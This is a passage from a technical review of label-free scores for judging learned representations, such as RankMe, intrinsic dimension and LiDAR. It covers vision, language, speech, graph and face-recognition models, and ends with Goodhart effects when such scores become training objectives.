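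RankMe's success seems to come largely from network width. The RegNets in the study have between 368 and 4,920 features. Wider networks can reach a higher RankMe, and they usually have more parameters, which tends to make them more accurate. When the researchers divided RankMe by the number of features, the correlation for RegNets went from 0.80 to −0.83 on EuroSAT and from 0.70 to −0.82 on Flowers-102. The divided score had a significant positive correlation in only one of the 24 combinations.

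The reversal does not prove that using a larger share of the available directions is harmful, because dividing can overcorrect. For spectra that follow a power law exactly, the figures are:

| Slope of the spectrum | Number of features | RankMe | RankMe ÷ features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 410 | 80% |
| 1 | 2,048 | 1,587 | 78% |
| 2 | 512 | 117 | 23% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 281 | 14% |

When the spectrum has a slope of 2, making the network four times as wide multiplies RankMe by 2.4 but lowers the divided score by about 40%. The two scores therefore rank the wide and narrow networks in opposite orders, even though both spectra have the same slope.

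Comparing models of similar width is a better check. The study's appendix does this with four groups: up to 520 features, 521 to 960, 961 to 1,792, and more than 1,792. RankMe's correlation is significant and positive in only three of the 24 combinations of width group and data set, and significant and negative in two. All three positive results are in the widest group, where the number of features still varies by more than a factor of two. Intrinsic dimension's correlation is significant in the expected direction in 16 combinations, including all eight for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

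These width groups mix architectures, which could hide a real relationship, as in the example. The study does not report results with both width and architecture held fixed, or how well the number of features alone would rank the models. If the number of features did as well as RankMe within an architecture class, computing the effective rank would add nothing. The results so far suggest that the number of features might come close.

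### Models trained without labels

Training objective matters as much as architecture. The next table shows the range of correlations over the six data sets and the number that are significant in the expected direction:

| Score | Self-supervised (32 models) | Significant | Supervised (209 models) | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | −0.18 to 0.62 | 2 of 6 | 0.18 to 0.52 | 5 of 6 |
| NESum | 0.37 to 0.89 | 6 of 6 | −0.28 to 0.36 | 2 of 6 |
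| Self-Cluster | −0.91 to −0.25 | 5 of 6 | −0.15 to 0.09 | 0 of 6 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.88 to 0.28 | 5 of 6 | −0.66 to −0.11 | 3 of 6 |

RankMe was designed for self-supervised encoders, but here it works for them on only two data sets, Places-365 and EuroSAT. Width could again be the reason, because the group includes VICReg ResNets with up to 4,096 features and newer DINOv3 transformers with as few as 384. In tests by Mordacq and colleagues, a DINOv3 model with 1,024 features was 14 points more accurate on ImageNet than a VICReg ResNet-50 with twice as many. Dividing RankMe by the number of features raises its correlation for this group from 0.23 to 0.61 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.33 to 0.50 on ImageNet. But on Flowers-102 the correlation only rises from −0.18 to 0.02, and on EuroSAT it falls from 0.62 to zero.

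NESum and Self-Cluster rank self-supervised models much better than supervised ones. Arputharaj and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: many self-supervised methods, unlike ordinary training with labels, are designed to spread features out to avoid collapse, so an even spread is a sign that the training worked.

Intrinsic dimension also ranks the models well except on EuroSAT. Its correlation on ImageNet is −0.46. Mordacq and colleagues found a stronger negative correlation, −0.74, with their spanning-tree estimator on 33 models. This is further evidence against assuming that a higher dimension is better, at least when nothing else is known about the models.

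Counting significant results may understate how reliable the scores are for the self-supervised models, because there are only 32 of them. In a group that small, a correlation must be at least about 0.35 to be significant, even if all the models are independent. RankMe's correlation of 0.33 on ImageNet falls short, while a weaker correlation of 0.24 is significant among the 209 supervised models.

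The study's list also labels at least three models as self-supervised even though it shows that their developers later fine-tuned them on ImageNet. It includes the base and large DINOv2 models twice, from different repositories. The bootstrap allows for such duplicates, but they leave fewer distinct models in the group.

The paper is also inconsistent about Self-Cluster. Its discussion describes the score as significant for self-supervised models on all six data sets, but an earlier passage says five. Five is correct, because the correlation of −0.25 on EuroSAT in the results table is not significant.

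### When the choice of probe changes the result

The condition number is the largest singular value of the features divided by the smallest. Models with a higher condition number were more accurate under the least-squares probe, even though a high value normally makes a least-squares solution numerically unstable. The correlation was significant on four of the six data sets and strongest on EuroSAT, at 0.55. With the nearest-neighbour classifier, it was close to zero on four data sets and reached only 0.33 on EuroSAT. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that the condition number reflects the numerical behaviour of the least-squares solver rather than the quality of the representation, and they drop it from the rest of their analysis.

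The probe's very small penalty may be part of the reason. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images and each feature vector has length 1, so the squared singular values add up to 50,000. A direction with a millionth of that total has a squared singular value of 0.05. By the formula given earlier, the probe still recovers 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or 98%, of any label pattern along that direction, even though the direction has almost no effect on which image is nearest. Features with many weak directions have a high condition number, and the least-squares probe can use those directions while the nearest-neighbour classifier can't.

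The results for narrow models fit this explanation. Among those with up to 520 features, the condition number's correlation with accuracy on Food-101 was 0.46 under least squares and −0.63 under nearest neighbours. But the solver can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained a linear probe by gradient descent instead, the correlation on CIFAR-100 was 0.35, about the same as the 0.33 from the least-squares formula. Among RegNets, the condition number had a correlation of 0.75 with nearest-neighbour accuracy on Places-365. The condition number tends to grow with the number of features, so width probably accounts for some of its success, as it does for RankMe's.

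The choice of probe matters even more for Self-Cluster. Among the 55 vision transformers, its correlation with accuracy on EuroSAT was −0.08 under least squares and −0.94 under nearest neighbours. Some agreement with the nearest-neighbour classifier is expected, because both use the cosine similarity between images. The score might be very useful to a developer who plans to search for similar images, but it would be almost useless to one who plans to train a linear classifier.

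The choice of probe can even reverse the sign of RankMe's correlation with accuracy. On DTD, a collection of texture photographs and one of four further data sets in the appendix, the correlation among the 64 ResNets was −0.69 with a least-squares probe and 0.68 with a nearest-neighbour probe. Overfitting is a likely cause. The official training split has 1,880 images, slightly fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50, and a least-squares probe with almost no penalty does especially badly when the number of images is close to the number of features. The wide networks, which have the highest RankMe, would then be affected most. Intrinsic dimension was much less sensitive to the choice of probe, and its correlations on the six main data sets were about equally strong with both.

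### A second large comparison

Tsitsulin and colleagues found almost the opposite for RankMe and NESum in a larger pool of more than 1,000 supervised networks, where NESum predicted accuracy but RankMe did not. Among the 209 supervised models here, RankMe is significantly related to accuracy on five data sets, while NESum is significant in the expected direction on only two. On EuroSAT, a higher NESum goes with significantly lower accuracy.

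Both studies could be right, because their pools contain different mixtures of architectures and widths, and the invented example shows that the mixture alone can create or hide a correlation. The disagreement suggests that a result from one pool of supervised models, even a large one, does not carry over to another. Tsitsulin and colleagues found no single best score for supervised models, though they considered some robust enough to be useful. They also tried the scores on simple graph embeddings, which represent each node of a network, such as a person in a social network, as a list of numbers. Arputharaj and colleagues tested only image classification.

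### Which uses the results support

The 260-model study directly tests only the hardest of the four uses described at the start, ranking unrelated models. Intrinsic dimension is the best of the scores tested for this, and it could help someone drop the weakest candidates from a long list when the later task is recognising objects. It is a poor guide for scenes and satellite images. The ImageNet result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most models saw ImageNet during training, many with its labels. The study reports only correlations, so it does not show how accurate the top-ranked model would be or how large the selection regret is.

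In the study, many working vision transformers trained with labels have a Self-Cluster score close to 1, the value for complete collapse. Using a fixed threshold to detect failed runs would therefore reject working models. A developer could still compare a run with earlier runs of the same method, where an unusual score is more informative.

The results are weak evidence about whether the scores can be used to choose checkpoints or hyperparameters. RankMe's high correlations within an architecture class seem to come from differences in width (the number of features). Runs that differ only in their hyperparameters usually have the same width, so those correlations give little support for using RankMe to choose hyperparameters. RankMe's failure among models of similar width doesn't refute its original results either, because Garrido and colleagues computed it from the embeddings and recommended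 it only for comparing runs of one method, whereas the 260-model study had to use the representations and mixed many methods.

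## Do the scores hold beyond image classification?

Apart from a few results on speech and segmentation, the evidence so far comes from image classification. Small language models allow a stricter test, because researchers can train many of them and change one setting at a time. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings). They ran five searches at each size, varying batch size, weight decay, learning rate, how far the learning rate falls by the end of training, and the amount of text, from 8 to 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The same baseline appears in all five searches, so there seem to be only 84 distinct configurations.

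### Weights and representations in 108 language models

A language model turns the text so far into a list of features, and an output matrix, W, converts those features into a rating for each of 50,304 possible next tokens. Kulkarni and colleagues mainly studied W, whose entries are weights that stay the same whatever the text. They also studied H, a table of the final-layer features at the last token of many texts. RankMe uses features, so only the results for H test it directly.

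The next table gives Spearman's rho between effective rank and loss. Lower loss is better, so a negative value means higher rank goes with a better model. The adjusted values control for all the training settings, and an asterisk marks the statistically significant ones.

| Where they measured the loss | W | W, adjusted | H | H, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of text used in training | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
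| Program code | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Training-type text, after compressing the model | −0.69 | −0.21* | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Mathematical text, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31* |

Before adjustment, both correlations are strong. Models with a high-rank output matrix tended to be better, while models with high-rank features tended to be worse. Model size seems to explain much of both correlations. A linear adjustment for only size and amount of text shrinks those in the first row to −0.21 for W and −0.01 for H. Another adjustment, based on a standard formula for how loss falls with size and data, leaves them at −0.72 and 0.73. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the fitted formula may have removed little of the effect of size.

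The adjustment for all settings is stricter than a developer needs. If larger batches raised both rank and quality, a developer could use rank to find a good batch size, but this adjustment would remove that correlation. The linear adjustment for size and data is closer to what a developer needs, and it still leaves only a weak link for W and none for H. Adding the rank of W also did not improve predictions of loss from size, compute and amount of text.

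The searches show why rank and quality come apart:

| Change in training | Rank of W | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, can fall in larger ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10% of its peak, not 0–1% | Rises | Rises |
| More text | Rises | Falls |
| Higher or lower learning rate throughout | Changes little | Changes a lot |

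Because the amount of text was fixed, larger batches also meant fewer updates: 8 billion tokens allow about 122,000 updates at a batch size of 32 and 7,600 at 512. Part of the effect on rank may come from W staying closer to its random starting point. A matrix of independent random numbers with the shape of W has an effective rank above 99% of its maximum, though it is useless for prediction. The effect of more text is also unclear, because the researchers increased the batch size along with the amount of text.

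Rank is also only loosely related to loss in individual models. Among those with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5, the rank of W varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Other geometric measures did no better. Isotropy, which measures how evenly the rows of W cover different directions, had an adjusted correlation of −0.28 with loss on text like the training data, but only −0.16 with loss on code.

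Earlier studies had blamed low rank for the way smaller models in Pythia, a family of public language models, get worse late in training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model that matched the smallest Pythia except in the arrangement of one type of layer. Its loss did not get worse, and its rank did not collapse. When they trained it on less text with small batches, its rank fell much further but its loss still did not get worse, so low rank alone doesn't cause the decline.

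An extremely low rank was still a useful sign that compression, which stores the weights with fewer digits, could harm a model. Some of the 4-million-parameter models had a very low rank and performed well, but their loss rose sharply when they were compressed.

Language models also have an unusually good label-free alternative to rank: loss on ordinary held-out text, which predicted loss on code much better than rank did. Unlike SimCLR's loss, it has no temperature that changes its scale, so it can be compared between models that use the same tokens. However, neither this loss nor rank reliably predicted results after fine-tuning. All these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently.

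### Why other language studies are more favourable

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, found strong links between geometric scores and performance, but they compared layers within a finished model. Their main score, matrix entropy, is similar to the logarithm of RankMe but uses squared singular values. For the singular values 10, 1, 1, 1, the exponential of matrix entropy is 1.18, while RankMe is 2.2. They also computed LiDAR and other scores that compare altered copies of a text.

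On 32 tasks such as classifying and clustering texts, a layer near the middle usually did best, beating the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, every score tested was strongly related to how well each layer performed. However, this was mainly measured with distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 whether the relationship is positive or negative, so a developer can't tell from it whether to pick the layer with the highest score or the lowest. Layer depth could also produce the relationship, as in the α-ReQ experiments.

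*Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.43 between a layer's entropy and its performance on a broad knowledge test in Meta's Llama3-8B, so layers with lower entropy tended to do better. A rule based on this might not transfer to image models. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose through the last layer in four of the five image transformers they examined. The exception, AIM, did best in its middle layers. It predicts image patches one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens.

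Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Diff-eRank*, compared whole models, but mostly models of different sizes. Their score is the effective rank of an untrained model's features minus that of the trained model's, computed over the tokens of each text. A higher value means that training compressed the features more, so for a given starting rank the score favours *lower* rank, the opposite of RankMe. These are the results for five models from the OPT family on PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks) and OpenBookQA (school science):

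| Parameters | PIQA accuracy | PIQA Diff-eRank | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 61.9% | 4.65 | 27.6% | 1.41 |
| 1.3 billion | 71.4% | 6.29 | 33.2% | 2.14 |
| 2.7 billion | 73.3% | 6.77 | 37.0% | 2.34 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.6% | 6.95 | 36.0% | 2.28 |
| 13 billion | 76.7% | 7.27 | 36.6% | 3.03 |

Diff-eRank ranks the models perfectly on PIQA, but so does the number of parameters, which takes no calculation. On OpenBookQA, rho is 0.9 for Diff-eRank and 0.7 for the number of parameters, a small difference with only five models. For these two tests, Wei and colleagues gave the models each question together with its correct answer, so the scores in the table are not strictly label-free. But they found the same upward trend on general text and in two other model families.

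On general text, Diff-eRank rose with model size only in the last layer. In the first layer, it fell from 73 in the smallest model to 42 in the largest.

These results are compatible with those of Kulkarni and colleagues, who also found that higher-rank features went with worse models until they accounted for model size. The two studies measure somewhat different things, since one looks at the tokens within a text and the other at the last tokens of many texts. Neither study shows that feature rank can be used to pick the better of two language models of the same size, which is what a developer would usually need.

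### Speech layers

For speech, *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank* (Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues, 2024) found that when models were compared at the same layer, higher rank went with better performance on various tasks, including tasks with unfamiliar kinds of audio. But rank did not reliably identify the best layer for a task, so the paper suggests using it to monitor training.

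### Bank customers, shoppers and films

Shestov, Klenitskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Metric for Unsupervised Embedding Quality Evaluation*, tested scores on records of what people buy and watch, and introduced a score called Persistence. It is based on balls that grow at the same rate around each point in feature space. As the balls grow, separate clumps of points merge, and loops form and then fill in. Persistence adds up how long the clumps and loops last, and divides the total by the largest distance between any two points.

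The part of Persistence that counts clumps is proportional to the length of the minimum spanning tree that IdEst uses. But a higher Persistence score is normally taken as better, and for a fixed number of points the score tends to rise with intrinsic dimension, whereas IdEst favours a low dimension.

The table gives Spearman's rho and the performance of the model selected using each score. The bank task was to predict customers' gender and age group from their transactions. For the online shoppers, performance is the sum of results on several tasks.

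| Score | Bank: rho | Bank: chosen model | Shoppers: rho | Shoppers: chosen model | Films: rho, sign removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.56 | 0.728 | 0.84 | 2.263 | 0.76 |
| NESum | 0.53 | 0.697 | 0.30 | 2.263 | 0.71 |
| RankMe | 0.53 | 0.710 | 0.69 | 2.241 | 0.66 |
| α-ReQ | 0.27 | 0.644 | 0.04 | 2.241 | 0.45 |

Persistence has the highest correlation in every column. Its advantage in choosing models is smaller, and on the shoppers data NESum was equally good for this purpose despite a much lower correlation. α-ReQ did as well as RankMe there, although its ranking was close to random. Shestov and colleagues do not report the best model in each pool, so the selection regret is unknown. They also varied the number of features, from 32 to 1,024 for the bank data, which may account for some of the correlations, as it seemed to among the 260 vision models.

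More seriously, lower scores went with better recommendations in the film results, so the researchers removed the signs from the correlations. A developer who followed the usual rule of picking the highest score would have tended to choose a poor model. The researchers attribute this to the models being trained directly for one known task, whereas the scores are meant for representations that will serve many.

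### Graphs

In *LOBSTUR*, Jeong and Donnat (2025) choose settings for graph neural networks, which learn a representation of each node in a graph. They check whether separate training runs agree, an idea similar to Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking. They train networks on different altered copies of the graph and measure how closely a linear map can align their features. Collapsed features can also agree closely, so they first reject settings whose features have a stable rank below 2.

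They tested this more directly on three sets of tissue images, which already contain many separate graphs and so don't need artificial copies. Choosing one setting by agreement gave selection regrets of 0.2, 0 and 0.7 percentage points.

Jeong and Donnat then used each score to choose among four training methods and their settings on ten benchmark data sets. On the six classification tasks, the choices made with LOBSTUR and with stable rank both averaged 0.68, just above RankMe's 0.66. An uninformed baseline, one method with default settings, averaged 0.41. Jeong and Donnat report that LOBSTUR improves on this baseline by 65.9%, but RankMe improves on it by over 60% and doesn't need repeated training on altered graphs.

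On the four regression tasks, which involve predicting a number for each node, the settings selected with LOBSTUR averaged 0.34, the default settings 0.30, and those selected with RankMe 0.25. RankMe's low average comes from one data set, a social network of Twitch users, where its selection scored 0.15 and the default 0.47. Without that data set, RankMe would have averaged higher than the default.

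### Faces with the wrong names

Rank can also mislead people who are choosing training data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, trained face-recognition networks on collections of different sizes. They also gave random wrong identities to some images in one collection. The table shows their normalised scores converted back into effective ranks, out of a possible 1,024.

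| Training images | Wrong identities added | Effective rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | None | 452 | 90.4% |
| 12 million | None | 572 | 94.4% |
| 42 million | None | 798 | 96.3% |
| 12 million | 10% | 666 | 93.5% |
| 12 million | 20% | 771 | 90.8% |
| 12 million | 40% | 982 | 72.0% |

More images raised both rank and accuracy, but wrong identities raised rank while lowering accuracy. The highest rank in the table belongs to the worst data. The collection with 20% wrong identities has nearly the same rank as the one with 42 million images, although its accuracy is 5.5 points lower.

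The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.29 between effective rank and accuracy. That figure matches the correlation over seven of its eight data sets, leaving out the one with 40% wrong identities; over all eight, the correlation is −0.14. The paper's own score orders all eight perfectly by adding a measure of how often neighbouring faces share an identity, but that measure requires the identity labels.

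### How stable are the labelled rankings?

All these comparisons treat a labelled result as the truth, but labelled rankings can also change between tests meant to measure the same ability. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) took networks from twelve self-supervised methods, trained a linear classifier on each using ImageNet, and tested them on five related sets of images or labels.

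Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet v2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way. The correlation was also 0.99 for the original photographs with corrected labels, but about 0.6 for artistic renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. DINO came first on ImageNet with 75.1% but seventh on renditions with 18.9%. MoCo came third on ImageNet with 74.4% and first on renditions with 24.4%.

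Even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't mean that small gains carry over. In the published accuracies, 13 pairs of methods differ by one point or less on ImageNet, excluding one exact tie. On ImageNet v2, six of these pairs kept their order, six reversed and one tied. All 52 pairs that differ by more than one point kept their order. Some of the reversals could be due to chance, since ImageNet v2 has only 10,000 images, but that is also a reason not to trust a one-point lead.

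So if one score's choice is half a point less accurate than another's on ImageNet, it could easily be the better choice on a new set of similar photographs. A selection regret of ten points or more is much less likely to disappear, at least on similar images. Even a score that tracked ImageNet accuracy perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches or renditions.

The choice of probe adds further uncertainty. *Which Model to Transfer?* (2020) compares choosing a pretrained model for a labelled task by the accuracy of a linear classifier with choosing one by the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour choice was worse on half the data sets and about equal on the rest. Where it was worse, the two classifiers must have favoured different models, as they also did on some data sets in the 260-model study.

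### How noise caps a correlation

Random error in the measurements lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship is perfect. Suppose that each measured value is a true value plus independent noise. The noise makes the measurements more spread out but doesn't help them vary together, so

r_observed = r_true × √(R_S × R_Q).

Here R_S is the reliability of the label-free score and R_Q is the reliability of the labelled result. Reliability is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the measured values. The true correlation, r_true, cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation tends to be at most √(R_S × R_Q), although chance can push it higher in a small pool.

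Take a test on 10,000 images. For a model with 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about half a percentage point. If the label-free score has no noise at all, the cap depends on how much the models truly differ:

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability of measured accuracy | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 1 point | 0.80 | 0.89 |
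| 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 points | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Noise hardly matters in a pool that mixes failed and successful runs, but among a few well-tuned models it could make even a perfect score look mediocre. If the score is also noisy, with a reliability of 0.9, the cap in the second row falls from 0.89 to 0.85.

The real cap may be higher than this, because models tested on the same images tend to misclassify the same ones, so part of the error is shared and cancels when they are compared. It may also be lower, because retraining a model from a different random start changes its accuracy, and a larger test set does not remove that variation. A researcher can estimate reliability by training every configuration twice and correlating the two sets of results. If the labelled results have a reliability of 0.8 and the score is noise-free, an observed correlation of 0.60 suggests a true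 one of about 0.67.

This kind of noise could explain part of the weak link between rank and loss among language models of the same size, since Kulkarni and colleagues appear to have trained each configuration only once. But noise pulls correlations towards zero and can make a positive relationship negative only by chance. It therefore poorly explains the face-recognition results, where accuracy fell at every step as the share of wrong identities and the effective rank both rose.

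## What happens when a score becomes a training objective?

Several self-supervised methods already train towards the quantities that label-free scores measure. Their losses include a term that spreads the features out, mainly to prevent collapse, so training pushes up something close to effective rank. These methods are therefore a natural place to look for Goodhart effects.

### How VICReg raises rank

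Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, add up three weighted terms, computed on a batch of embeddings with D features:

- The invariance term is the mean squared difference between the embeddings of two views of the same image.
- The variance term is (1/D) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − sⱼ), where sⱼ is the standard deviation of feature j over the batch.
- The covariance term is (1/D) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ², where C is the covariance matrix of the features.

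The variance term stays positive until every feature has a standard deviation of at least 1, which rules out complete collapse. It doesn't rule out dimensional collapse, because D copies of one feature would satisfy it. The covariance term penalises those copies. For two features with a standard deviation of 1, the values are:

| Correlation between the features | Variance term | Covariance term | RankMe |
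|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.93 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The same link holds for any number of features. The squared entries of C add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, Σλ². If every feature has variance 1, the diagonal contributes D to that sum, so the covariance term c equals (Σλ² − D)/D. It reaches zero only when every eigenvalue is 1, which is also where RankMe reaches its maximum for centred embeddings. The participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², another common count of the directions in use, then equals D/(1 + c). As long as the variances stay at 1, lowering VICReg's covariance term is therefore equivalent to raising the participation ratio.

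Only the invariance term ties the embeddings to what the images contain.

### LeJEPA's Gaussian target

LeJEPA (2025), whose loss came up earlier as a possible score, has a stricter target. It trains the embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this is the best distribution when the later task is unknown. They prove that, for a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, features spread unevenly across directions always make some task harder than evenly spread features with the same total variance would. Without the penalty, uneven features increase the total variance of the probe's fitted weights. For nearest-neighbour and kernel probes, they also prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the distribution with the least bias.

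The first result concerns the worst case, but uneven features make some tasks harder and others easier. By the formula given earlier, a probe with a penalty of 1 recovers half of any label pattern if both squared singular values are 1. If they are 1.9 and 0.1, it recovers 66% of a pattern along the strong direction and 9% along the weak one. Das and Chaudhari (2026) make this objection in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, and add that natural tasks have structure that can suit uneven features. The second result is about weights rather than predictions, and rescaling the features doesn't change the predictions of an unpenalised probe.

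LeJEPA pursues its target with a term called SIGReg. It projects the batch onto many random directions and compares the projections in each direction with a standard normal distribution, using

∫ w(t) |φ(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt,

where φ(t) is the average of exp(itp) over the projections p, and w is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If the projections matched in every direction, the embeddings would be exactly isotropic Gaussian.

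Das and Chaudhari show that a batch can pass this test without having the property. They restricted batches of 256 embeddings with 64 features to fewer dimensions, then adjusted the embeddings to minimize SIGReg. Every batch that filled only 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those that filled only 32. Larger batches made these failures easier to detect, but more random directions did not. When embeddings fill r of d dimensions evenly, their spread along a random direction has a variance of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)) across directions, which is 0.010 for 48 of 64. Sampling noise adds a variance of about 2/n for a batch of n. This is 0.002 for 1,024 embeddings but 0.008 for 256, where the real unevenness barely exceeds the noise.

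This is a clear, small-scale Goodhart effect, because optimisation drove the statistic to an excellent value even though the batches lacked the property it tests for. No encoder produced those batches, but Das and Chaudhari also find that trained LeJEPA embeddings have a participation ratio far below the number of features.

They then built a regulariser that controls the lengths and the directions of the embeddings separately. A true isotropic Gaussian also requires length and direction to be independent, so they trained one version with a penalty on dependence and one without it. The results are averages over three runs on a 100-class part of ImageNet:

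| Regulariser | Dependence between length and direction | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 86.8 | 78.9% |
| Lengths, directions and independence | 18.7 | 80.0% |
| Lengths and directions only | 114.7 | 81.0% |

Enforcing the full target more effectively than SIGReg does improved results, but dropping part of the target improved them more. Das and Chaudhari's explanation is that the independence penalty interferes with the matching term, which naturally gives ambiguous images shorter embeddings because the loss from a mismatch grows with the square of the length. High rank does not seem to be the problem, since they prove that if the lengths and directions have the right distributions, every eigenvalue lies within 2/√d of 1, which is 0.125 for the 256 features used here.

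### RankMe's fading correlation

If training towards a score weakens its link with quality, the correlation between them might fall as training goes on. Thilak and colleagues saved checkpoints from VICReg runs with 32 different settings and compared each score with linear-probe accuracy at five points in training. Spearman's rho was:

| Passes through ImageNet | RankMe | RankMe on altered views | LiDAR |
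|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

VICReg's loss encourages high rank, and RankMe became less informative the longer models trained with that loss, while LiDAR became more informative. Goodhart's law would predict this pattern.

Other explanations are plausible. Early in training, runs that learn quickly may have both higher rank and higher accuracy, so speed alone could produce a correlation that fades once the slower runs catch up. The covariance term may also bring the ranks of many runs close together, so that their RankMe scores differ only slightly. With 32 runs, a correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so chance could account for part of the fall. Noise in the measured accuracies is a less likely cause. LiDAR's correlation with the same accuracies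 reached 0.92, which implies, by the formula for noisy measurements, that the accuracies have a reliability of about 0.84 or higher.

VICReg's loss acts on the embeddings, but Thilak and colleagues computed both scores in the table on the representations. LiDAR did far worse on the embeddings, which the loss optimises most directly. The table therefore doesn't show that LiDAR stays reliable under direct optimisation.

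The searches over single settings show more clearly where RankMe failed. In the search over the covariance term's weight, choosing by RankMe lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. In the search over the weight on matching views, it lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, while choosing by LiDAR lowered it by 0.2. A low weight on matching leaves the spreading terms relatively stronger, which can raise rank without making the features more useful. This result fits a Goodhart effect better than the time course does, although it comes from a single choice in one search.

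### Raising rank, and lowering it

Adding a term that targets rank to an existing recipe is a more direct test. Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024), in *WERank*, do this through the network's weights. Their penalty is

Σₗ αₗ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖,

where Wₗ holds the weights of layer l, αₗ sets the strength of the penalty, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty keeps each layer from shrinking some directions much more than others. Their reason for acting on every layer is that a direction lost early in the network can't reappear later.

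They added the penalty to BGRL, a version of BYOL for graphs, and report that it raised rank. Accuracy rose on all four data sets in their first comparison:

| Data set | BGRL | With WERank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 89.41% | 89.54% | 0.13 |
| CiteSeer | 81.47% | 82.44% | 0.97 |
| PubMed | 87.12% | 87.51% | 0.39 |
| DBLP | 85.57% | 85.73% | 0.16 |

Each of the four gains is smaller than the standard deviation of the results, which ranges from about 0.5 to 1.5 points. If the penalty had no effect, all four would still be gains by chance about 6% of the time. The results suggest at most a small benefit, similar to that from raising local intrinsic dimension, described earlier.

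Sentence embeddings gave the opposite result. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied SimCSE, which fine-tunes the language model BERT with a contrastive loss. SimCSE creates two views of a sentence by passing it through the network twice, with different units randomly switched off each time. The test measures how well the cosine similarity of two sentences' embeddings matches human ratings of how similar their meanings are.

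During fine-tuning, rank rose steeply and then declined. Its correlation with performance across checkpoints was 0.85 during the rise and −0.81 during the decline. A researcher who had checked the score only during the rise would have wrongly expected higher rank to mean better performance during the decline.

Jung and colleagues then changed the rank in both directions by adding or subtracting a multiple of the eigenvalues' entropy. The development-set score, averaged over ten random seeds, was 80.9 with no added term, 75.7 with a term that raised rank throughout, and 84.1 with one that lowered it. On seven test sets, lowering the rank from 324 to 195 improved SimCSE's average from 76.3 to 78.0. Four newer methods, whose ranks were already lower, improved by only 0.07 to 0.29 points.

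This is among the clearest evidence available, because only the pressure on rank changes. It shows that a higher rank can cause worse performance. But the experiment started from an already trained language model, and cosine similarity is an unusual test. It counts every direction according to its spread, whereas a linear probe can learn to ignore an unhelpful direction.

### When the groups are unequal

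Spreading features evenly can also suit the data poorly. Assran and colleagues argue in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) that methods including SimCLR and VICReg favour features that sort images into groups of equal size. This bias does little harm on ImageNet, whose classes are close to equal in size. They found that it can hurt when the training images are unevenly spread across classes, and that favouring unequal groups improved the representations.

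Suppose 90% of the photographs in a collection show sparrows and 10% show eagles. Grouping them by species gives an effective number of groups (the exponential of the entropy of the shares) of only 1.38. Grouping them by light and dark backgrounds, if these are equally common, gives 2. A method that favours equal groups would group by background, although a later task probably requires species. A developer with wildlife photographs can't assume that a training term or score that worked on ImageNet will work on theirs.

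### Longer training and worse segmentation

The late decline in segmentation that Dai and colleagues found in all sixteen methods is another case in which further training made results worse. Overfitting to ImageNet does not explain the decline, because when they trained and tested DINO on the same collection of everyday scenes, the overlap between predicted and true regions still fell from a peak of 36.3% to 32.3% by the end of training. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

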